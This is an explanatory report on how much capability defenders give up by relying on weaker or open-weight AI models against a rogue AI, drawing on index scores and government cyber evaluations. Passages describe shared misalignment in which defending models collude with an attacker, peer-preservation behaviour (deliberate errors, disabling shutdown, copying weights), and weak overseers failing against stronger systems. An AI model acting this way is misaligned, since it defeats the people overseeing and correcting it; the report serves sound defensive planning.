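# The capability cost of defending with non-frontier AI models

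## Why would anyone defend with a model that is not the best?

A large language model is an AI system that reads and writes text, including computer code, and can operate a computer when its developer connects it to the right software. Organisations use these models to protect their networks and to supervise other AI systems, and some now face attackers that are themselves AI systems. The frontier model is the most capable model that exists at a given date, whether or not the public can use it. Any measurably weaker model of the same date is a non-frontier model. A defender who relies on a non-frontier model gives up some ability. How much now matters in practice, because one proposal for dealing with a rogue AI system (one that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it) calls for defending with many different models. Only one model at a time can be the best, so most of the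 others will be weaker.

Defenders can use AI models for several kinds of work. A model can read a program's source code and report flaws, so that the maintainers can fix them before anyone writes an exploit, a working method of using a flaw to break in. It can watch logs, the records that computers keep of logins, commands and file transfers, and flag unusual activity. It can also check the code or answers of another AI system. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) calls this "AI oversight" when language models score or help to train other language models. After a break-in, a model can trace what the intruder touched and help staff lock accounts and restore machines. The main measure for most of this work is the miss rate, the share of real attacks or flaws that the defender fails to catch, though false alarms also take up staff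 time.

Content moderation is an older example. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, claimed in a 2023 TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, that automatic detection of hate speech on Facebook was about 25% five years earlier and that the proportion taken down automatically had since reached 95%. These are the company's own figures, and people who post hate speech probe the filter far less skillfully than a rogue system as capable as the frontier model would.

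### The argument for a defensive portfolio

If the rogue system is a copy or close relative of the frontier model, and every defender uses that model too, the attacker can test its attacks on a copy of itself. If the model tends to overlook some kind of malicious code, every defender will overlook it, and one such blind spot may be enough for an attack to succeed. Shared misalignment would be worse. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) uses "misalignment" to mean the disparity between what people intend and what an AI system actually optimises. If training gave the attacker an aim that conflicts with its developer's, the same training may have given the defending copies that aim too. They might leave the attacker's logins out of their reports or approve its code.

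Both cases are shared failures, which disable all copies or relatives of a model at once. A defensive portfolio is a set of different models that share the work of defence so that they do not all fail together.

The general problem is older than these models and is called algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the formal version to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker but, when many of them share it, leave society worse off than noisier judges who err independently. In security, each organisation that picks the strongest model acts reasonably, but together they create a single point of failure.

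The fear that a defender might side with the attacker is reasonable, but buying from a different company does not remove it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, uses the term *peer-preservation* for behaviour that protects another model although nobody assigned that goal. Every model in the study showed it, in ways that included making deliberate errors, disabling shutdown processes and copying out model weights. The models came from at least six developers, American and Chinese.

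### Who expects AI systems to check one another

Bengio's essay proposes a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments, to build safe defensive AI systems. The laboratories would share advances with each other but keep their defensive methods secret from everyone else, because a rogue system with internet access could study anything they published. If one laboratory released a rogue system, on purpose or by accident, Bengio hopes it would face "several good AIs of at least equal capability".

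The defenders' equality with the attacker depends on sharing between laboratories. Bengio warns that if one laboratory is substantially ahead, its rogue system could become the single dominant power. He would prefer the defenders to be smarter than the attacker.

LeCun describes a similar picture, though he holds nearly the opposite view of the risk. In an interview with TIME in early 2024, he stood by calling the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterous" and argued for releasing models openly, so that progress is fast and the "bad guys" trail behind. In his view, badly behaved AI would be countered by "smarter, good AIs taking them down", as police and armies do with people. He also wanted variety for its own sake, and compared diverse AI assistants to a diverse press.

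Bengio assumed that defenders would be at least as capable as attackers, and LeCun assumed they would be more capable, so neither was arguing for weaker defenders. But Bengio also expected commercial laboratories to keep important discoveries from one another. If he is right, the models in any real portfolio will be unequal.

Their more recent comments do not settle the point. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio then called for preventing such incidents instead of cleaning up afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun had "zero concerns" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test models.

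A weaker system may be unable to check a stronger one at all. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) tested this with games between an overseer and a stronger opponent, measuring the gap in ability in Elo points, as in chess ratings. (A chess player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 91% of the available game points.) At a gap of 400, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about hidden backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower still against stronger systems. These success rates are poor for a defence that relies on one weaker checker, although the games are quite different from a working network, and the rate at the same gap varied more than fivefold depending on the task.

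Debate's better showing fits a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains, they proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The assumption is that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. Later theory supports the method even against much stronger opponents, under idealised conditions. But debate helps mainly with checking another system's work, because an intruder in a network does not take part in a debate.

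*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also gives direct evidence of how a weaker checker goes wrong. In the study, models judged other models' multiple-choice answers. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. It also accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A weak defender checking a strong system's work could therefore both raise false alarms and miss real faults.

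### How different are different models?

A weaker model is worth using when it fails on different occasions from the strong one. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture, and also between more accurate models, even when they shared neither.

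Using a measure that corrects for accuracy, Goel and colleagues also found that the leading models have grown more similar as they have improved. The correction is needed because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions just by both being right. The measure is zero for such a pair and rises towards one as the models' mistakes become more alike. If the best models of rival companies tend to make the same mistakes, a weaker model may be more independent, which is a reason to consider models further down the rankings.

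*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, which it tentatively attributes to overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture. Weaker models share much of this with stronger ones. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement depends on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one includes. These studies show that models from different companies differ less than one would expect from their having different makers, but none of them used live attacks, so how much the models would differ in security work remains unknown.

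### The three kinds of alternative

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is available only through its developer's service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the practical advantages of open weights. A defender can host the model privately without sending data to the provider, adapt it to a particular task, and pay only for computing. The provider also cannot change or withdraw it, which may matter as much as the model being different if the defence has to work in an emergency. Small organisations can benefit too. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware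 match frontier performance within a year. The drawback is that attackers can download the same models and strip out their safeguards.

A defender might choose an older model because users have had time to learn its weaknesses, and because the rogue system cannot have corrupted the training of a model finished before that system existed. But an older model from the rogue system's developer may carry an early form of the same flaw. If the model is closed, its developer can also retire it.

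Second-tier models trail the frontier on the day of their release. Some are a leading developer's smaller models, which tend to be cheaper and faster; others are the best models from developers that are further behind. A leading developer's smaller model is convenient but not very independent of its frontier model. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a model from the rival Llama family 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate by ten percentage points. A rival developer's model is more likely to be different, unless it gained its ability through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which may pass on habits as well as skill.

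The kinds of non-frontier model overlap. A Chinese company's best model may be both open-weight and second-tier, and in a year it will also belong to an older generation.

### How people measure the shortfall

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the closed frontier. The 8 points are the gap, meaning the difference in score on the same date, and the four months are the lag, meaning the time since the frontier was at the weaker model's current level. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of the lag for cyber work is longer, at six to seven months.

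Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% finishes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The doubling time is how long the frontier's horizon takes to double. Defenders can use it to convert a model's lag into a difference in task length, since a model exactly one doubling time behind the frontier can handle tasks half as long as the frontier model can.

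Scores also depend on test conditions, including the token budget and the harness. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, each about the size of a short word. The token budget limits how many a model may read and write on a task, and so how much computing it may use. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at its short cyber tasks and 100 million for a run through a simulated network. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up the work and checks the results. A good harness can raise a model's score without changing the model.

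### Three costs and one question

"Cost" can mean lower ability, as when a weaker model misses attacks that the frontier model would have caught. It can also mean the extra money and computing that a weaker model needs to reach the same result, though the weaker model is sometimes cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2, based on the developers' advertised prices. The actual price of an open-weight model may vary with the company that hosts it. The saving may not extend to harder tasks, on which the weaker model may need many attempts or never succeed.

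Running several models also takes more work. Each one needs hosting or a contract, a harness and updates, and somebody has to decide what happens when two of them disagree. Kim and colleagues advise measuring a judge's errors separately for every model that it judges, which means twelve sets of measurements for four models that all check one another.

Adding weaker models to a defence improves protection only if the benefit of their being different outweighs the loss from their lower ability. Suppose two defences have the same money and staff and face the same frontier-level rogue system. One uses only the frontier model, and the other uses a portfolio that includes weaker ones. Let p be the chance that a shared failure has disabled the frontier model as a defender. Let L be how much the portfolio raises the miss rate when the frontier model is sound, and G how much it lowers the miss rate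 when the frontier model has failed. The portfolio gives better protection if p × G is larger than (1 − p) × L. The studies of shared errors provide some evidence about G but none about p, which remains a judgement about how likely a common misalignment is.

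## How far behind the best model are the alternatives in general ability?

While the frontier model is sound, the capability a portfolio loses depends on how much weaker its other models are. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of September 2026, the closest rival developer's best model scored less than one point below the top model. The best open-weight model scored about five points below it, a model that had led the field a year earlier about twelve, and one small enough to run on a home computer about twenty. The frontier gains roughly 14 points a year, so replacing the top model with one of these sets a defender back by three weeks to almost a year and a half.

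### What a point is worth

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks because a single one no longer distinguishes between models once the best of them answer nearly everything correctly. A statistical procedure uses results from models that took the same tests to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score. The scale has no upper limit. Epoch AI arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. In theory, ten points represent the same advance anywhere on the scale.

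On any one benchmark, a defender's expected result follows an S-shaped curve as the index score rises. The curve is flat near zero, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. The same gap in index score can therefore lower the result only slightly on an easy test but to almost zero on a hard one.

Science questions alone can understate how far an older model is behind the best one, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 shows. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives the model 152 points in November 2026, a year after its release, when the best model had 173. Opus 4.5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the best result by any model was 97%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, it solved 5% and the best result was 100%. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Opus 4.8, which was six months old and 13 points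 behind the best model, solved 56% of the same problems.

Gaps in index points can also be expressed in terms of the time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete. When the index was new, Epoch AI noted that a five-point gain went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. If that relation still holds, a model five points behind the frontier can complete tasks about half as long as the frontier model can, and a model eight points behind can complete tasks about a third as long. These figures are rough because the index wasn't designed for this conversion.

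### Lag and gap on one graph

On a graph of index score against date, the frontier is a staircase that rises each time a model beats the record. The best open-weight model is a point below the staircase at today's date. The gap is the distance straight up from that point to the staircase, in index points, and the lag is the distance straight left, in months.

The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, even if the best model overall stays the same. The gap changes only when somebody releases a model that sets a record for its group, sometimes by a lot. On 15 July 2026, the best open-weight model in the index, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 10.5 points behind. The next day another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, and the gap halved to 5.2 points.

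Because of jumps like this, a comparison on a single day can mislead, and Epoch AI averaged over many days in its study of May 2026. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, take the open-weight model with the highest index score among those already available.
2. Look back through the models that held the overall record, and find the last date on which the record-holder was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
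3. Count the days since that date.
4. Average the counts.

Judging whether one model is "not significantly better" than another is difficult because each index score is an estimate, and a different choice of benchmarks would have produced a slightly different one. To measure this variation, Epoch AI used many bootstrap samples. For each sample, a computer draws benchmark results at random from the real set, so that some appear several times and others drop out, and recalculates every model's score. Epoch AI treated an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier record-holder if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

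This test is lenient, because an open-weight model can lose to the older model in 19 samples out of 20 and still count as level with it. The test compares the models within each sample. A sample that makes one model look better often does the same for nearby models, so the difference between two models can be more certain than their separate error bars suggest.

The four-month lag comes from this test. It grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher than that of the model it was catching up with. The gap in points doesn't depend on such a test, because it is the average of the differences on each day. That average is 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI's previous edition, from October 2025, found an average lag of three months and an average gap of about 7 points.

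The size of the lag depends on whether small differences in score count, as the last day of the study illustrates. On 28 May, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.6 points, and the leader was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4. The first record-holder to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, released on 18 November 2025. By the strict rule, the open-weight model was therefore a little over six months behind. But Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models, released in December, scored only two or three points higher than Kimi K2.6, with error bars several points wide. If those count as ties, the first clearly better model is GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, and the lag falls to less than four months.

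### Why eight points is more than four months

The 8-point gap suggests a longer delay than the headline lag does. In an analysis of index data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that pace, the frontier gains 8 points in almost seven months, and at 15 points a year it would do so in a little over six.

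Most of the difference comes from the lenient test, since the strict rule alone raises the lag to six months. The rest may come from treating the frontier as a staircase, which stays flat until a better model appears. Epoch AI counts back to the last day of a step, weeks or months after the frontier first reached that level. A straight line through the same data has no flat steps, so it can put the matching date earlier.

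For a defender, six or seven months is the better figure. The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI's test of how recent a frontier model could be without the data showing it to be superior at the 5% level. That test treats the weaker model as equal unless the data show otherwise, but an attacker gains from using a better model whether or not the difference is statistically significant.

How many months a gap represents also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Models without extended reasoning had advanced by only 6 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap would have meant 16 months. When the frontier moves faster, the same gap converts to fewer months, but the defender's weaker model is still just as far below the attacker's.

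Another index shows how lag and gap can give opposite impressions. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, to measure how long each record-setting open-weight model trailed the first closed model to reach the same score. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was nine points ahead at 60. The method also measures lag on the day an open-weight model is released, when the lag is smallest, and leaves out the weeks of waiting for the next one.

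The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much as the rule. The record on the ECI passed GLM-5.2's score in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro came out. Ignoring error bars, GLM-5.2 was therefore at release seven months behind on the ECI, compared with three to four months on the other index.

### What each kind of alternative costs

Epoch AI's main study compares open-weight models with the frontier, but a defender can also choose a rival developer's best model, a smaller model or an older one. The table compares all these options using index scores from Epoch AI's 1 September 2026 data. The gap is each model's distance in points from Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model at the time. The last column converts that gap into months at a rate of 14 points a year.

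| Kind of alternative | Model, developer and release | ECI score (90% interval) | Gap in points | Months of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring model | Claude Fable 5, Anthropic, June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 0 | 0 |
| Rival developer's best | GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI, April 2026 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Rival developer's best | Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google, August 2026 | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 5.4 | 4.6 |
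| Rival developer's best | Grok 4.6, xAI, August 2026 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Rival developer's best | Muse Spark 1.2, Meta, August 2026 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Open-weight | Kimi K3, Moonshot, July 2026 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Open-weight | GLM-5.2, Z.ai, June 2026 | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Smaller model | Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic, June 2026 | 155.9 (153.2–157.9) | 6.6 | 5.7 |
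| Smaller model | GPT-5.4 Mini, OpenAI, March 2026 | 149.3 (147.8–151.0) | 13.2 | 11.3 |
| Smaller model | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google, July 2026 | 145.2 (142.4–146.8) | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Older generation | Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic, February 2026 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Older generation | GPT-5, OpenAI, August 2025 | 150 (fixed by definition) | 12.5 | 10.7 |
| Open-weight, for consumer hardware | Gemma 4 31B, Google, April 2026 | 142.4 (139.1–144.2) | 20.1 | 17.2 |

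A second supplier is by far the cheapest form of diversity, provided that the two suppliers are Anthropic and OpenAI. Their best models are less than a point apart, and the error bars overlap so much that the true order could be the reverse. Artificial Analysis found the same closeness with newer models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 each, and Astra reached that score at about 40% of the cost per task. (The company revises its index from time to time, so these scores do not compare with those from June.)

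Adding a third supplier means a much larger drop in capability than adding a second. The best models from Google, xAI and Meta trailed the top model by 5 to 7 points, and none scored higher than Kimi K3. This was a recent change. In the May edition, Google's and Anthropic's best models were about 3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro and Meta's was about 4 behind, while the best open-weight model was almost 8 behind. A defender could then have bought from four leading American developers and kept every model well above the best open-weight one. By September, going beyond the top two developers meant giving up about as much capability as switching to the open-weight Kimi K3. However, Google's entry in the table is from its Flash series, a name it has used for its smaller models, so its score may reflect which models Google had released more than what it could build.

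The smaller models in the table vary most, with scores spread over almost 11 points. Claude Sonnet 5 was only slightly further behind than the third-placed developers, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released a month after Fable 5, scored about the same as frontier models from the spring of 2025. A buyer therefore can't infer much about how far behind a model is just from knowing that it is a leading developer's cheaper option.

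All these figures are from a single day. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever new results arrive, and older scores can move by two or three points even if the model hasn't been retested. GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 in the May edition to 161.7 in September, while Meta's first Muse Spark fell from 155.1 to 152.6. Comparing scores from different editions could create or erase half of the gap between two models.

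Using the September scores also raises the headline gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on 28 May from 7.8 to 10.7 points, which is near the top of the interval Epoch AI gave for its average. The strict lag on that day does not change, because Kimi K2.6 still falls between the same two steps of the staircase. In this case, at least, the lag was the steadier measure, although the gap is a better measure of what a defender gives up.

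### How long does the best model stay the best?

The table measures how much capability each alternative loses relative to Claude Fable 5. In practice, few defenders would have the leading model for long. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Thirteen models held the record between September 2024 and June 2026, so a new one took over about every seven and a half weeks. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. The lead passed from one developer to another only five times. The other changes took place within one company, as when GPT-5.4 Pro replaced GPT-5.3 Codex after a month.

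An organisation that always wants the frontier model would have to replace its main defensive model six or seven times a year. Each replacement means new tests, an adjusted harness and fresh measurements of what the model tends to miss. Switching twice a year might be more realistic. With the frontier rising by 14 points a year, the organisation would then be about 3.5 points behind on average and 7 points behind just before each switch, even if it switched to the best available model each time.

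Using a portfolio of models sacrifices somewhat less general ability than a comparison with the newest frontier model implies, because the proper comparison is with the model the defender would otherwise use, which is usually a few months old. An organisation with a six-month-old frontier model would lose no general ability by adding a new open-weight model that trails the current frontier by five points. This advantage disappears if the defender is equally slow to update the rest of the portfolio, because those models will be out of date too.

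An older model can fall far behind quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 was 7.5 points behind the leader in the September data. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* listed it at 156 points, 17 behind the best model at the time. The gap grew because the frontier had moved much faster than its long-run average; the revised index had raised Opus 4.6's own score by a point. A defender who keeps an old model because its training predates the rogue system should expect the gap to widen this quickly now and then.

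The ability a defender gives up by using a second supplier also changes over time. In January 2025, Anthropic's best model in the index was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than 8 points behind OpenAI's o1. By June 2026, Anthropic was in the lead. By contrast, a defender who had always used OpenAI's best released model since September 2024 would never have been more than about 3 points behind the leading model, on the September scores. Relying on that one developer would have meant giving up little ability, which may help to explain why monoculture is attractive.

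### Models for consumer hardware

A small clinic or local government office may want a model that runs on a computer in the building and keeps working when an attack cuts the connection to a cloud provider.

Epoch AI's 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year now looks optimistic, since a year is about the best one can expect on the newer index scores. Models with 30 to 35 billion parameters fit on an expensive consumer card if the user compresses them. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a model of this size, came out in April 2026 with a score of 145.0, which the frontier had passed almost exactly 12 months before. Gemma 4 31B, from the same month, scored just below o1, which was more than 15 months old by then. Both scores have error bars of about plus or minus 2 or 3 points, so the difference between the two models could easily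 be smaller.

Measuring the lag on the day of release also understates it for anyone who keeps using the model. Someone who installed that Qwen model in April and was still using it on 1 September was almost 17 months behind. By the rough rule that five points halve the length of task a model can complete, Gemma's 20-point gap means it can manage tasks about one-sixteenth as long as the frontier model can. Such a model may still be able to sort routine alerts, but it is a poor candidate for following an intruder through several days of activity.

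### Private tests and unreleased models

Epoch AI thinks its estimate may understate the gap. One reason is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, than on public ones. Developers can raise a public score by training on material that resembles the test or, by accident, on the test itself. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that makers of open-weight models do this more than other developers.

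Open-weight models have recently trailed the closed frontier by roughly eight to ten months on eight private benchmarks and four to six months on nine public ones. For each benchmark, the lag is based on the time between a closed model first reaching a given score, such as 45%, and an open-weight model first reaching it. That time counts towards the lag at the open-weight model's release date. The two groups of benchmarks share no tests, yet the lag changed in much the same way in both, which makes it less likely that a few odd tests explain the difference between the private and public results.

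But about 110 data points over several years are not many, and an AI model made most of the initial decisions about which ones to accept. Some of the older scores come from the developers. Several of the private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI, for example, has had access to parts of FrontierMath. Such access would help closed models reach high scores sooner, making the lag look longer than it is. Testing more closed models than open ones would have the same effect, because the first model to reach a given score has often had some luck, and a larger group has more chances to be lucky.

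Part of the gap between open-weight models and the best model on private benchmarks could come from faulty hosting rather than a lack of ability. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developer's own service and use an outside company that promises not to store data. If that company has set the model up badly, the model's answers can be slightly worse, and a tester may not notice. This is only partly reassuring for defenders, who would often use the same companies for the same reason and could therefore get the same weaker answers. Defenders who host the model in-house could make similar mistakes.

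*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, open-weight models had still not caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models after 11 months. It listed Alibaba's Qwen3 among the models that had reached only the level of DeepSeek's earlier reasoning model. But on the ECI, a reasoning version of Qwen3 from July 2025 scored above OpenAI's o1 just seven months after o1's release. Both results can be right if Qwen3 had become very good at the kinds of questions found in most benchmarks and less good at unusual ones.

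Defence against a rogue system is probably more like the strange questions, because an attacker has good reason to avoid methods that appear in public tests and training data. Large closed laboratories may also have an advantage in ordinary work that neither type of benchmark captures, because they have more business customers and more feedback from real use. Nobody has measured this advantage properly. Epoch AI also tested whether models could reason about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on that task in September 2026, which is in the middle of the other estimates.

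Nearly every correction with a clear direction lengthens Epoch AI's estimated lag of four months. The strict rule adds two months, and private tests suggest a longer lag still. One cannot simply double the four months, though, because the index already includes some private tests. Anyone planning a defence around open-weight models would do better to assume a lag of six to ten months than four.

The best existing model may also be more capable than any in the index. The index includes only models with enough public test results, and Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A rogue system could well be one of those models. The index also leaves out some open-weight models until they have enough results, but this made little difference in May 2026. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had no score in that edition,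 and it later scored 149.2, below Kimi K2.6.

General scores can also understate the ability of highly specialised models, which Epoch AI warns may rank low on its general index despite being very capable in their own field. A model trained mainly to find software flaws might rank low because the index also counts chess puzzles and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI therefore keeps a separate index for cyber work, which draws on many security benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

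## How far behind are they in cyber work?

Estimates from 2026 put open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber work, about the same as their lag in general ability. How much this lag hurts a defender varies a lot by task. On short security exercises, the best open-weight models nearly match closed ones. But when British and American government testers had models attack 41 known flaws in a web browser's code in July 2026, the strongest open-weight model took full control in none of them, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

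### Short exercises and a long break-in

AISI used two kinds of test in its July 2026 comparison. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as attacking a website, breaking encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. AISI gave every model five attempts at each task and compared the average success rates.

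GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both models matched the same older models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 20 times as many tokens. Eight expert tasks are too few to compare models reliably on the hardest work, because a single task can shift a model's average at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

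The other test was "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network built for practising attacks). It imitates a company with about 20 computers in four separate parts of a network. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stopped making progress. This matched Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new.

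A small difference in skill can become a large one over a long chain of steps. Suppose one model completes each step 95% of the time, another completes each step 90% of the time, and any failure ends the attack. On a single step, the two are hard to tell apart. Over 32 steps, the better model finishes about 19% of runs and the weaker one about 3%. Real models can retry a failed step, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show how the lag can be four months on short tasks and almost seven months on a long attack.

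AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the skill for a particular step or because they lost track of a long plan. The difference matters to defenders because a model that can't write a certain kind of exploit may still be good at watching logs, but one that loses track of long plans would also struggle to investigate an intrusion over several days.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also made no special effort to tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Both 2026 figures are an improvement on the lag of 6 to 10 months that AISI measured internally for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

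### Turning a flaw into an exploit

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable in cyber work as Opus 4.6, which matches AISI's results on narrow tasks. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings and first checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores, so faulty hosting is unlikely to explain the results.

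CAISI also found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was six months behind in general but only four months behind in cyber work. Despite the smaller gap, the individual scores, in per cent, suggest that cyber work is not one of the model's stronger areas.

| Benchmark and task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
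|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench: rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive: break into a vulnerable program in a security contest | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench: build an exploit for a known browser flaw | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

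Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. GLM-5.2 was almost level with it on science questions but scored little more than a third as high on ExploitBench. The table also shows that how much capability a defender loses by using a rival developer's model depends on the task. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Mythos Preview on the contest problems but far behind it on exploits.

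ExploitBench, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The tester gives the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it. The model then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can, without having to find the flaw first. The score is based on 16 milestones, which range from crashing the program, through reading and writing its memory at will, to running any code the attacker likes (arbitrary code execution).

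AISI and CAISI used the same benchmark when they jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 later in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution. Its score amounts to about five of 16 milestones for a typical flaw, so it often got partway to an exploit that would give an attacker control.

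On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can start again after each failure, but it usually isn't enough for a defender who has to stop a particular attack.

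The joint assessment was preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wide. GLM-5.2 also scored three points higher than in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, a larger change than expected from the standard error of 0.9 points. Scores on the same benchmark can evidently vary a little between runs, but by far less than the 44 points that separated Kimi K3 from the leaders.

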